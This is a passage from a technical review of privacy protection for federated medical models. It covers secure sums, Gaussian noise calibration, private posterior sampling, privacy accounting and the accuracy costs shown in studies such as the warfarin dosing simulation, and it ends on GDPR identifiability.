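The bigger weakness is that the rules check one output at a time. Two posteriors fitted to data that differ by one patient can both pass, although comparing them can reveal that patient's record. Avraam and colleagues recommend loading a fixed snapshot of the data instead of a live database, so that new patients don't enter the data one by one, and having a person check the results before publication. A network that exchanges posteriors as files can write similar rules into its analysis script and require a minimum number of new patients between releases.

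### Adding up in secret

Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2017), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data*, securely aggregate data by splitting each site's contribution between several servers, so that only the total becomes known. Suppose three hospitals want to add up their complication counts using two servers, and everyone keeps only the last four digits of any number. Each hospital sends the first server its count plus a random number, and sends the second server the number that cancels the random one.

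| Hospital | Complications | To the first server | To the second server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 4,820 | 5,183 |
| B | 6 | 9,132 | 874 |
| C | 2 | 360 | 9,642 |
| Total, last four digits | 11 | 4,312 | 5,699 |

The two server totals add up to 10,011, whose last four digits give the right answer, 11. Each server receives only random numbers, so a hospital's count stays secret unless the operators of all the servers collude. The computing time is trivial for a regression. With ten servers, adding up 100 numbers from each of 100 parties took about two seconds, not counting encryption.

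This method suits BFI, whose formulas use only sums over sites. The coordinator can compute exactly the same combined posterior as before from the totals of Âₖ, Λₖ and Âₖθ̂ₖ. However, it can no longer compare the hospitals' coefficients or find a hospital that coded a variable differently. The method is harder to use for models with a random intercept for each site, because the coordinator needs each site's totals separately. It doesn't apply to a chain, which has no sum to protect.

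A secure sum hides which hospital a number came from, but the total can still describe one person. If only one patient in the whole network has a certain tumour subtype, the row for that subtype in the summed Gram matrix is a copy of that patient's characteristics, and the matching entry of X'y is the patient's outcome. Subtracting one total from another can also reveal a single hospital's summary, if ten hospitals contribute to the first total and only nine of them contribute, with the same numbers, to the second. Encryption alone can't prevent these leaks, because the correct totals themselves reveal the information.

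### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what an observer sees. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in the method, so a method that always gives the same answer for the same data can satisfy this requirement only if it ignores the data.

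This definition covers the informed adversary of the previous section, who knows every record but one. Suppose this adversary thinks two versions of the unknown record are equally likely. If δ is zero, seeing the output can raise the probability they assign to the true version to at most 62% when ε is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 4. When ε is above 10, the definition guarantees almost no protection.

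Heikkilä and colleagues describe δ as the probability with which the guarantee may fail. It has to be much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of patients, because a hospital that picked one patient at random and published the full record would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/N.

Unlike the protection from any disclosure rule, the privacy guarantee from added noise holds whatever anyone does with the output, provided they don't go back to the data. The coordinator can therefore combine noisy summaries, publish the result or pass it down a chain without weakening the guarantee.

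### Noise for three yes-or-no variables

The Gaussian mechanism adds normal noise to every number in a release. The amount depends on the sensitivity Δ, the furthest that changing one record can move the whole list of numbers, measured as a straight-line distance. The classical formula for the standard deviation of the noise is

σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With three variables coded 0 or 1, each patient adds a matrix xx' to the Gram matrix. The squares of its nine entries sum to at most 9, so its length is at most 3. Replacing a patient removes one such matrix and adds another, so Hanada and colleagues use 3 + 3 = 6 as the sensitivity. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise standard deviation σ is about 58.

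| | 30 patients | 30,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical count, if half the patients have the characteristic | 15 | 15,000 |
| Ordinary sampling error in that count | 2.7 | 87 |
| Privacy noise | 58 | 58 |

The noise overwhelms the small site's count. At the large site it is only 0.4% of the count, but it is fairer to compare it with sampling error, which every study has. The noise raises the total error there from 87 to 104. For such a count, privacy noise exceeds sampling error at sites with fewer than about 13,500 patients.

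A site can do much better without weakening the guarantee. The figure of 6 is only an upper bound, because two patients' matrices can't both have length 3 and point in opposite directions. Checking all pairs of patients gives a true sensitivity of 3, which halves the noise to 29. The formula is also wasteful. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, derive the exact condition, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

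Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε × Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ

A computer can solve this for σ in an instant. Here it gives 21, and the break-even point falls to about 1,800 patients.

The classical formula holds only when ε and δ are both between 0 and 1. As ε grows beyond 1, the formula eventually gives too little noise. Balle and Wang prove that σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε) for any δ of practical interest, and this bound falls more slowly than the formula as ε grows. Their exact condition works for any ε, so there is little reason to use anything else.

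Adding noise to totals is easier than adding it to fitted coefficients. In logistic regression with three yes-or-no predictors and a prior precision of 1, the best simple bound on how far one patient can move the MAP estimate is 4 on the log-odds scale. The exact condition then requires noise of 28, which is far larger than any medical effect. If all predictors are categorical, a site can instead add noise to its table of counts. Changing one record moves one patient between two cells, so the sensitivity is √2 and the noise is about 10 per cell.

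### Private mixed models in one round

Hanada and colleagues apply the Gaussian mechanism to linear models with a random intercept for each site. Each site sends two matrices, one with the sums of products of its outcome and covariates, and one with the products of its column totals. These reproduce the pooled likelihood exactly if no noise is added. The coordinator puts the noisy matrices into the same likelihood formula and maximizes it as if they were exact. It estimates the standard errors from the variation among the sites' results, which includes the effect of the added noise.

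The estimates provably converge to the right values as the number of sites grows, even if every site stays small. The mean squared error due to noise is proportional to σ²/K, where K is the number of sites. Halving ε doubles σ, so a network needs four times as many sites to keep this error the same.

Their first simulation tested whether noise stops the recovery of records. They added noise to the Gram matrices of the small simulated sites from the previous section, rounded the results to whole numbers and searched for records that fit. They ran each setting 10,000 times. With moderate noise, the search almost never recovered a whole table, and the share of correct individual entries fell as the noise grew.

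Hanada and colleagues report a setting ε₀, but the real ε is 2p times ε₀, where p is the number of covariates. With three covariates, ε₀ = 4 means ε = 24, far outside the range where the classical formula they use is valid. The formula gives noise of 0.78, below the minimum of 0.87 that Balle and Wang's exact condition requires for the stated sensitivity of 6. With the true sensitivity of 3, that condition gives an ε of about 16 at the simulation's fairly loose δ of 0.01, so one record could still change the probability of an output by a factor of about nine million.

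The simulation therefore shows that noise defeats one particular attack, which is useful but far from a guarantee of privacy. Even this protection weakens at settings that add less noise. For example, with three variables and ε₀ = 16, the noise is 0.19, and rounding recovers the exact matrix more than 90% of the time.

The second simulation measures accuracy with six covariates. Four in five sites had 2 to 10 patients, and the rest had 50 to 100. The table gives the average reported standard error of one coefficient divided by the actual spread of its estimates, a ratio that should be close to 1.

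| Sites | No noise | ε₀ = 16 | ε₀ = 12 | ε₀ = 8 | ε₀ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.86 | 49 | 308 | 1,206 | 1,349 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 20 | 298 | 1,556 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 33 | 1,095 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 409 |

The enormous values probably come from a minority of runs in which noise made the summed matrix almost impossible to invert. An analyst would notice a standard error a thousand times too large, but would have no usable result. With 50 sites and ε₀ = 8, adding noise only for three sensitive covariates reduces the ratio from 298 to 0.98, but leaves the other covariates unprotected.

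The real data were the Philadelphia COVID-19 tests, with 15,524 records from 88 clinics. The outcome was the PCR cycle threshold, which is lower when a sample contains more virus. The covariates were sex, age, drive-through testing and the interaction of age with sex. Hanada and colleagues added fresh noise 10,000 times at each setting. In the table, the error is the distance between the coefficients with and without noise, and ε is calculated for four covariates.

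| ε₀ | ε | Error, median | Error, worst 1% of runs | Standard error relative to no noise, median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 64 | 0.004 | 0.013 or more | 1.02 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.008 | 0.025 or more | 1.08 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.016 | 0.052 or more | 1.31 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.035 | 165 or more | 2.04 |

Hanada and colleagues call ε₀ = 4 stringent and conclude that meaningful privacy reduces efficiency only slightly. An ε of 32 does not provide meaningful privacy by the usual standard. At ε = 8, which is still weak, at least one run in ten failed completely, with errors above 40. An ε of 0.5 would need 16 times as much noise as ε = 8.

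The sensitivity of the second matrix also grows with the size of the site, but the noise in the simulations doesn't. If 50 patients at a site have a characteristic, for example, the square of that total is 2,500, and one more patient raises it to 2,601. A site could avoid this problem by adding noise to the totals themselves and letting the coordinator multiply them.

Better methods exist for ordinary linear regression. *Near-Optimal Private Linear Regression via Iterative Hessian Mixing* (Lev, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AdaSSP as the leading baseline. AdaSSP also adds noise to X'X and X'y, but it then applies a ridge penalty that adapts to the data, so the matrix stays safe to invert. The same remedy might well prevent the exploding standard errors. Lev and colleagues' own method multiplies the covariates by random matrices over several steps, and it consistently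 beat AdaSSP in their tests. However, it returns only coefficients, so a site would have to use more of its privacy allowance to release a precision matrix before a coordinator could weight them.

### One posterior draw

A posterior draw is already random, so it can be private without added noise. *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues, 2013) shows that this works under certain conditions on the model and prior. An informative prior gives more privacy because the posterior then depends less on the data.

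Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, give a simple version of the result. If every possible record has a log-likelihood between −B and B at every parameter value, one draw from the posterior is differentially private with ε = 4B and δ = 0. Replacing a record changes the likelihood at any parameter value and the constant that makes the posterior add up to one by a factor of at most e^(2B) each.

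The privacy guarantee depends on B. If the model allows a complication rate of exactly zero, an observed complication has a log-likelihood of minus infinity at that rate, and there is no guarantee. Restricting the rate to between 1% and 99% gives B = 4.6 and ε = 18, which is still too weak to be useful. To reach a chosen ε, the site multiplies the log-likelihood and the log prior by ε/4B before sampling. For ε = 0.5 that factor is 0.027, so each patient's data get about 1/37 of their usual weight, much as under a power prior.

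In large samples, the draw's variance is 1 + 4B/ε times that of the best ordinary estimate, which is about 38 here. A hospital with 4,000 patients would release a draw about as accurate as an ordinary estimate from 106 patients.

Sending many draws makes the guarantee useless because their ε values add up. Ten thousand draws with ε = 0.5 each have a total ε of 5,000. Dividing a total of 0.5 among them would give each patient a weight of about three millionths, and the draws would contain almost no information about the data. The theorem therefore provides no useful protection for the long lists of draws in Consensus Monte Carlo and FLaG-MCMC.

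Wang and colleagues offer a way around this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampler that uses a random batch of records and adds noise at each step. If the steps are small enough, that noise gives an (ε, δ) privacy guarantee for the whole run, and the site can release many draws from it. The draws are correlated and only approximate the posterior, so a receiver would need to check them before using them as a prior.

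Dimitrakakis and colleagues suggest answering all later questions from one fixed set of posterior draws. Further questions then reveal nothing more about the patients, unlike repeated queries to a live server.

### Noise during fitting

For models without sufficient statistics, a site can add noise while it fits the posterior. In private variational inference, as Heikkilä and colleagues describe it, each step uses a sum of contributions from individual patients. The site clips each contribution to a maximum length and adds noise to the sum. Clipping keeps the sensitivity finite even for a neural network, but it distorts the fit if the limit is too low.

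Every step uses up some privacy because it uses the patients' records again. Partitioned variational inference has the same problem, since the coordinator returns to each site several times. The site can add noise to each local training step or to the change it sends back. Either way, for the same overall privacy guarantee, ten visits to the same records need about 3.2 times as much Gaussian noise per visit as a single visit does. Returning more often to correct a site's factor therefore makes each correction noisier.

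Heikkilä and colleagues reduce the noise in linear regression by clipping extreme values to tighter limits. This lowers the sensitivity but biases the fit, and choosing the limits requires an extra private estimate of each variable's spread. Accuracy still improved markedly in their tests, even though that estimate used part of the privacy budget.

### Telling the model about the noise

An analyst who treats noisy summaries as exact gets intervals that are too narrow. Karwa, Kifer and Slavković (2015), in *Private Posterior distributions from Variational approximations*, treat the original data as missing instead. The likelihood of a noisy release Z is then a sum over every data set D that could have produced it:

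L(Z; θ) = Σ_D P(Z | D) × P(D | θ)

The first factor is the probability of the noise that would turn D into Z. The site can publish the type and amount of noise without weakening the guarantee, so the analyst can calculate this factor exactly.

Suppose hospital A has 3 complications in 40 operations and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, which turns the count into 8. An analysis that treats 8 as the true count and uses a flat prior gives a mean complication rate of 21%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. Its 95% interval starts at about 11%, which excludes the 7.5% in the hospital's own records. A noise-aware analysis weights every possible true count from 0 to 40 by how likely the noise is to turn it into 8. The mean is 23%, which is no more accurate, but the standard deviation rises to 12 points and the interval starts at about 2%, because they now include the uncertainty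 added by the noise.

With several variables, there are too many possible data sets to sum over. Karwa and colleagues therefore use a variational approximation for a classifier whose sufficient statistics are tables of counts. In their simulations, this approximation did better than ignoring the noise. Bernstein and Sheldon developed noise-aware methods for linear regression, which are closer to what hospitals would need for a Gram matrix.

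Noise-aware inference uses only the released numbers, so it causes no further privacy loss, but it requires the coordinator to model the noise. If the coordinator puts noisy matrices into the BFI formula without doing so, the combined posterior will understate the uncertainty, and the error will carry over to the next site in a chain.

### Keeping the account

Privacy losses add up only across releases that use the same patient's records. If ten hospitals with different patients each release a summary with ε = 0.5, each patient's guarantee is still 0.5, because a record affects only one release. A patient who attended two of the hospitals would have a total ε of 1.

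Privacy losses from releases about the same patients add up. Suppose a hospital publishes a new posterior every month with ε = 0.5, each time using all its patients so far. After a year, the total ε is 6 for the January patients and 0.5 for the December patients. If each release uses only the new month's patients, every patient's total stays at 0.5. The chain layout requires this anyway, to avoid counting patients twice. Each patient's total must also include releases from other studies, since an observer can compare releases from different networks.

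Adding up the privacy loss from each release overstates the total loss for Gaussian noise. An observer who averages 12 noisy copies of the same matrix reduces the noise by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Each copy therefore needs 3.5 times as much noise for the 12 together to give the same protection as a single release. For the three-variable Gram matrix, that raises the noise from 21 to 73, whereas dividing ε and δ by 12 and using the classical formula would raise it to 384.

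Hung and Yu (2025), in *Optimal Cox regression under federated differential privacy*, build this accounting into methods for survival data. Each site sets its own ε and δ. Methods with several rounds use different patients in each round, so the privacy loss doesn't add up across rounds. With ten equal rounds, each uses only a tenth of a site's patients.

They find that a site with n patients contributes information in proportion to the smaller of n and n²ε². By that measure, 100 patients count in full at ε = 0.5 but only as 25 at ε = 0.05. The formula describes how accuracy changes with n and ε but leaves out constants and logarithms, so a hospital shouldn't use it to plan a study. For example, it would count 30 patients in full at ε = 0.5, even though noise swamps the Gram matrix there.

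### Noise at each site or in the total

If each of N sites adds enough noise to protect its own summary, the total has N times the noise variance that one trusted party would need. Secure aggregation avoids most of this extra noise because nobody sees the separate summaries, so only the total needs full protection. Each site can then add a small share of the noise.

A site can subtract the noise it added itself, and colluding sites can subtract all of theirs. Heikkilä and colleagues prove that the privacy guarantee still holds if each of the N sites adds noise with variance σ²/(N − T − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise that one trusted party would need and T is the largest number of sites that might collude or drop out. The table applies this formula with σ = 21 to ten hospitals with 300 patients each, counting the patients who have a characteristic shared by half of them.

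| Who adds the noise | Noise in the total | Total error, including sampling error of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trusted party | 21 | 35 |
| Each site, in full | 67 | 72 |
| Each site, in part, with a secure sum and no collusion | 22 | 35 |
| Each site, in part, with a secure sum and up to three colluding | 27 | 39 |

Splitting the noise among hospitals works almost as well as trusting one party to add it, and Heikkilä and colleagues found no practical difference in prediction between the two. With only two hospitals, splitting the noise has no benefit because each can remove its own noise, so both must add the full amount.

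Each hospital's own summary now has very little protection. With no allowance for collusion, it contains noise of only 7 instead of 21. If all the servers collude, or someone steals the data from all of them, individual sites lose their guarantee. A hospital that doesn't trust the servers has to add the full noise itself. So does every site in a chain, because each posterior goes directly to the next hospital.

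## What privacy costs in predictive accuracy in medicine

Noise added to protect privacy is worth accepting only if the shared model still predicts better than one the hospital could fit to its own records. Large hospitals and national registries may gain almost nothing from sharing even without noise, so a small amount could leave them with a worse model than their own. Sharing has more to offer small hospitals and predictions of rare outcomes, so more noise is acceptable in those cases.

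### Four models, tested at every site

A fair study fits four models of the same outcome.

| Model | Fitted to | What it is for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | One site's records | Shows what the site can do alone |
| Shared, no noise | Exact summaries or updates from all sites | Its lead over the local model is the gain from sharing |
| Shared, with noise | The same, with noise at a stated ε and δ | Its lead over the local model is the net gain |
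| Pooled | All records together | Its lead over the shared model is the cost of keeping records apart |

Noise that lowers the AUC by only 0.02 sounds cheap, but not if sharing had raised it by 0.01.

Researchers should test every model separately at each site, on patients treated after those it was fitted to, because an average over sites can hide a hospital where accuracy falls. They should also draw the noise many times and report the bad runs, since a small median error can hide complete failures like those in Hanada and colleagues' COVID-19 data.

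Measuring the accuracy lost to privacy requires a calibration check as well as the AUC, because the AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. Suppose a privacy mechanism adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the intercept of a logistic regression. Every patient's log-odds shift by the same amount, so the AUC does not change, but a patient with a true risk of 2% could easily get a prediction of 1.2% or 3.3%.

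Measuring a model's accuracy in a subgroup requires enough events. With ten deaths among 200 patients, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.17, which is too wide to reveal most gaps between groups. Combining the subgroup's test results across sites would narrow the interval.

### What sharing gains before noise

In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used federated learning to fit a logistic regression to Danish and Norwegian registry data, predicting death within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. They compared it with each country's own model.

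| Model | AUC in Denmark | AUC in Norway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federated | 0.805 | 0.791 |
| Danish data only | 0.806 | 0.791 |
| Norwegian data only | 0.784 | 0.802 |

The federated model did not predict better in either country than that country's own model. In Norway, the Norwegian model scored higher than the federated one, though the intervals overlap widely. Wiqvist and colleagues conclude that federated learning improves generalizability, partly because the federated model's AUC differs by 0.014 between the countries, compared with 0.015 for the Danish model and 0.018 for the Norwegian one. The three gaps are far too similar to support that conclusion.

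One would expect a gain near zero here. The width of the intervals suggests roughly 1,000 deaths in the Danish test set and 400 in the Norwegian one, and the training sets were presumably larger. With that many deaths, each country's own data are enough to estimate the coefficients of a logistic regression well.

Ren, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, studied a neural network at two Florida hospitals, using data from 79,850 operations in Gainesville and 28,636 in Jacksonville. The network predicted nine complications from 402 variables known before surgery, and they tested it on later operations. The table shows the average of the nine AUCs. The federated figures are for SCAFFOLD, a version of federated averaging that corrects for differences between sites.

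| Model | Tested in Gainesville | Tested in Jacksonville |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hospital's own | 0.852 | 0.822 |
| The other hospital's | 0.773 | 0.801 |
| Federated | 0.854 | 0.823 |
| Pooled | 0.853 | 0.833 |

The federated model was much better than a model borrowed from the other hospital, but on average no better than the hospital's own model. Pooling the records would have helped Jacksonville slightly.

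The averages combine gains on some outcomes with losses on others. In Jacksonville, the federated model scored 0.71 for wound complications, compared with 0.68 for the local model, but 0.87 for long stays in intensive care, compared with 0.89. The code for the main procedure, an important predictor of those stays, was missing for 36% of Jacksonville's patients but only 5% of Gainesville's. Gainesville, the larger hospital, also had more influence on the shared network. When Ren and colleagues cut Gainesville's data to the size of Jacksonville's, the score for long stays in Jacksonville rose to 0.89, but Gainesville's results became clearly worse. They suggest fine-tuning the shared model at each hospital instead.

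The AUC also understated Jacksonville's loss. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on how many of the flagged patients have the complication. On that measure, the federated model scored 0.71 for long stays and the pooled model 0.77. Ren and colleagues did not report calibration. In their subgroup checks, all the shared models did worse for heart, chest and brain surgery than for other operations. The pooled model had similar gaps, so federated training probably did not cause them.

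Gains are larger when a site has few events, or when a model is used at a site whose data it was not trained on. For example, Seidi and colleagues' small simulated centres gained far more from plain averaging than the Florida hospitals did from SCAFFOLD. Ren and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 patients at 20 institutions in which a federated model generalized 38% better than local ones, measured by AUC.

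The gain over training alone can also vary a lot within one project. In *Personalized Federated Framework for OMOP-CDM MultiHospital Data*, Manjah, Remacle and colleagues predicted hospital readmissions from synthetic data and from one hospital's records divided into artificial sites. In one setting, plain averaging raised the mean score from 0.731 to 0.842, close to the pooled model's 0.86. In another, it raised the mean only from 0.680 to 0.696, while the pooled model reached 0.75. In that second setting, privacy protection that lowered the mean score by more than 0.016 would leave hospitals worse off, on average, than training alone.

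### The warfarin trial

The best-known warning about adding noise for privacy in medicine is a simulated trial of the blood thinner warfarin. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding, and the right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly for genetic reasons. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear regression to data from 2,644 patients to predict the dose from their genes, background and medical history.

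Model inversion uses a dosing model to guess a patient's genes from their dose. The attacker knows the dose and some background about the patient, tries every possible genotype in the model, and picks the one that best fits the dose, allowing for how common each genotype is. For one important gene, this was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing the most common variant. Differential privacy with ε of 1 or less largely stopped the attack.

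Fredrikson and colleagues simulated a 90-day trial with three groups to see how that protection would affect patients. One group started on the standard fixed dose, one on the dose from the ordinary model, and one on the dose from a private model. They simulated how each patient's clotting level responded to the dose, with simulated doctors adjusting it at regular visits. They then used published risk figures to convert clotting levels into risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

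At ε of 5 or less, the private models did more harm than the fixed dose, which uses no genetic data. The risk of death rose by up to 26%. The private models were better than the fixed dose only when ε was 20 or more, a level that offers hardly any formal protection. No real patients took part, but the design is a good model for other studies because it measures noise by its effect on patients and allows for doctors who correct a bad first dose.

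### Was there a leak to prevent?

The main objection is that the attack mostly revealed a fact about people in general. According to a tweet by pennmkse, Frank McSherry, who helped invent differential privacy, distinguishes "your secrets" from "secrets about you". Differential privacy protects only "your secrets", which nobody could learn without your record. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) likewise notes that model inversion may be impossible to prevent when the model reflects statistical facts about the population.

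*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) proposes comparing an attack against a fairer baseline, its success on people outside the training data. Only the extra success on people in the training data (members) counts as a leak. Francis and Wagner report that the warfarin attack was just 3% more accurate on members, which they call negligible. Fredrikson and colleagues put the difference at 4% and found in repeated tests that a difference of this kind was unlikely to be due to chance.

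The objection is largely right, and it explains why the trial went so badly. The attacker and the doctor use the same relationship between genes and dose, so noise that hides it from the attacker also hides it from the doctor. A hospital that only wants to remove the extra 3 or 4% has an easier task. That average is small, but the model could still reveal the genotypes of a few patients.

Some of the harm also came from how the noise was added. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) applied a simpler method to the same data, fitting a regression with a penalty on large coefficients and then adding noise to the result. The models were accurate at ε = 0.1, and the simulated risks of death, bleeding and stroke were much lower than with the 2014 method, especially at small ε. The more accurate models were also easier to invert, as expected if inversion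 relies on the same relationship that makes the model useful.

The penalty makes this possible because it limits how far one patient can move the coefficients. In the logistic example in the previous section, a prior precision of 1 required noise of 28. A precision of 100 would cut that to 0.28, but it would also pull the coefficients toward zero, which is acceptable only at a site with many patients. Choosing the penalty from the data also uses some of the privacy budget. Wu and colleagues needed an ε of 0.3 for their models when they tuned the penalty on the patients' records, compared with 0.1 when they set it without using the records.

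### Small groups lose most

Adding noise of a fixed size reduces accuracy most where counts are low. Suppose a hospital has two patient groups of publicly known size, with 200 deaths among 2,000 patients in one and 10 among 100 in the other. To release both death counts with differential privacy at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, it must add noise with a standard deviation of about 10 to each. The standard error of the death rate then rises from 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points in the larger group and from 3 to 10 points in the smaller one, where it is as large as the death rate itself.

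A neural network, such as one that reads scans, can have the same problem for another reason. Patients who differ from the majority tend to have the largest gradients in private training, so clipping removes more of what the network could learn from them. Either effect would barely change the overall AUC, because small groups contribute little to it.

### Complications of clot removal

*Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (Rijhwani, 2026) measured how much predictive accuracy was lost to noise at several values of ε. Mechanical thrombectomy is the removal of a blood clot with a catheter. The study used 8,617 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, and keyword rules assigned 6,491 of them to one of five complications. Its sites were manufacturers rather than hospitals, with seven treated individually and all the others grouped together.

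If a site has y reports of a complication over n years, a Gamma(a, b) prior for the yearly rate gives a Gamma(a + y, b + n) posterior, with a mean of (a + y)/(b + n). Each site therefore sends two numbers per complication in every round. Rijhwani ran 200 rounds, each using a random twentieth of the reports, and added noise in every round. The privacy accounting includes all 200 releases in full and does not reduce the calculated privacy loss for the random selection.

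The score in the table is the log-likelihood per held-out report. Unlike the AUC, it gets worse when the rates are wrong, even if their order is right. Only differences between scores are meaningful.

| Model | ε | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate posteriors for each site, no noise | None | 3.19 |
| Pooled, no noise | None | 2.93 |
| Separate posteriors, with noise | 21.55 | 0.47 |
| | 9.39 | −1.16 |
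| | 4.35 | −2.69 |
| | 2.09 | −5.78 |
| | 1.02 | −8.43 |

Even at ε = 21.55, adding noise makes a held-out report about 15 times less probable on average. Federated averaging and three related methods all scored −26.58 because they never moved from their starting values. Rijhwani did not tune their learning rates and says these results do not test well-tuned federated learning.

Most of the loss of accuracy comes from using 200 rounds. At ε = 2.09, the accumulated noise is equivalent to an error of about 68 reports in the total for each complication, and the rarest complication has only 307 reports. Releasing the full counts once would need noise of about 3.4 reports for the same guarantee under the same accounting. Further rounds are unnecessary because the counts are sufficient statistics. Sites could also send the number of years without noise, since no single report changes it.

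Rijhwani warns that the posteriors come out too narrow. Two hundred batches, each containing one twentieth of the reports, count every report ten times. If a site has 40 reports in 10 years, the posterior is as narrow as if it had 400 in 100 years. The mean is still four a year, but the standard deviation is 0.2 instead of 0.63. Dividing both totals by ten corrects the overcounting, but the result still leaves out the uncertainty from the privacy noise. A hospital that used the uncorrected posterior as its prior would give it ten times its proper weight.

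The model with separate posteriors beat the pooled one because manufacturers' devices have different complications, and the pooled model assumes they are alike. But a manufacturer could calculate its own posterior from its own reports, without sharing anything or adding noise. Rijhwani did not include such a local model, so the study measures how much the noise reduced accuracy but not whether sharing helped. The stated ε holds only if nobody sees more than the noisy total. If the separate posteriors leave the sites, each contains only its own share of the noise, and an ε of 2.09 becomes about 6.3.

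### When a noisy source is worth adding

A hospital may have to decide whether to use another site's noisy data before it has seen them. Kovačević, Cyffers and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics and Dataset Selection for Private Transfer Learning*, work out how much such data would lower the prediction error of a linear regression. Their estimator gives source c the weight

w_c = σ₁² / (σ_c² + τ_c²)

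where σ₁² and σ_c² are the variances of outcomes around the model's predictions at the receiving site and the source, and τ_c² is the variance of the privacy noise. A separate penalty keeps the source's coefficients close to the receiver's, and it is stronger if the sites are known to be similar. If the coefficients and the differences between sites follow normal distributions, Kovačević and colleagues prove that no other estimator has a lower average error.

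A noisy source therefore cannot make predictions worse on average unless the receiver gives it too much weight. For example, a receiver might estimate a single coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the source's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1 before noise is added and the true coefficients at the two sites typically differ by 0.1. Without the source, the receiver's typical error is 0.200.

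| Privacy noise in the source's estimate | Error if the receiver ignores noise and differences | Best weight on the source | Error with the best weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.120 | 67% | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.144 | 57% | 0.131 |
| 0.3 | 0.268 | 27% | 0.171 |
| 1.0 | 0.809 | 4% | 0.196 |

A receiver who ignores the noise should leave the source out once the noise exceeds about 0.2. A receiver who gives the source the best weight still gains when the noise is 1.0, but only by 2%, which would hardly cover the cost of the legal agreement.

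The gains were small in practice too. Kovačević and colleagues tested the theory on school grades, law school grades and Beijing house prices, with 100 records at the receiving site. Three well-chosen sources lowered the error for law school grades by 3.1% without noise and by 1.9% with a noise variance of 16. For house prices, the reductions were 4.4% and 3.2%. At the highest noise level, the first law school chosen using the theory helped no more than one chosen at random. Privacy protection at that level is still weak, since a noise variance of 16 gives an ε of about 8 if standardized grades lie between −3 and 3.

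Hospitals would find the theory hard to apply as it stands. In these tests, sources added noise to each person's outcome but released the predictors unchanged, which a hospital could not do with patient records. Another version also adds noise to the predictors, but the total privacy loss then grows with the number of predictors. Choosing sources also requires knowing how much the sites differ. Kovačević and colleagues estimated these differences from a separate half of the data, without privacy protection.

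### Choosing epsilon for a clinical model

The number of events at a site sets a lower limit on ε. The table gives the number of events a site needs to keep noise from raising the error in its event rate by more than 10%, for one release with δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Noise in the count | Events needed | Patients, if 10% have the event | Patients, if 2% have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 240 | 2,400 | 12,000 |
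| 1 | 3.7 | 66 | 660 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 19 | 190 | 950 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 6 | 60 | 300 |

A secure sum combines the events from all sites, so twelve hospitals with 20 deaths each could use an ε of 0.5, whereas one of them alone would need about 2. These figures are for a single count. The number of events needed grows with the square of the sensitivity, so a Gram matrix of three yes-or-no variables, which has a sensitivity of 3, needs about nine times as many.

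How much error is acceptable depends on what doctors do with the prediction. Suppose they give a preventive drug to anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. In a group of 1,000 patients with a true risk of 14%, the drug would prevent a third of the 140 expected events, or about 47. Noise added for privacy, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log-odds, has a 22% chance of pushing the group's prediction below 10%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance is 3%. The noise is the same for every patient, so if the prediction fell below 10%, none of them would get the drug. If a high prediction only led to an extra blood test, the hospital might reasonably accept the larger noise.

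The hospital should set an upper limit on ε based on privacy before looking at accuracy. It can then simulate data with the same size and event rate as its own, fit the local and noisy shared models at several values of ε below that limit, and count the wrong treatment decisions. Simulated data are better than real records because every trial on real records weakens the privacy guarantee.

The best choice is the smallest ε at which the noisy model still clearly beats the local one at every site, including in the bad runs and in the small groups that matter. If that value is above the upper limit, adding noise is unsuitable, and Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model instead.

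## Whether the law treats a fitted model as patient data, and how to decide on release

Neither EU nor US law has a special rule for fitted parameters. Under both, the question is whether somebody could use the numbers to identify a patient, so the same regression may count as patient data at a hospital with 20 patients but not at a registry with 100,000. If it does count, the hospital may still be able to send it. EU law permits research on personal data with a legal basis and safeguards, and US law permits it with, for example, the patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board.

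### The European test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if the data holder or anyone else has a means of identifying that person and is reasonably likely to use it. Anonymous information falls outside the regulation.

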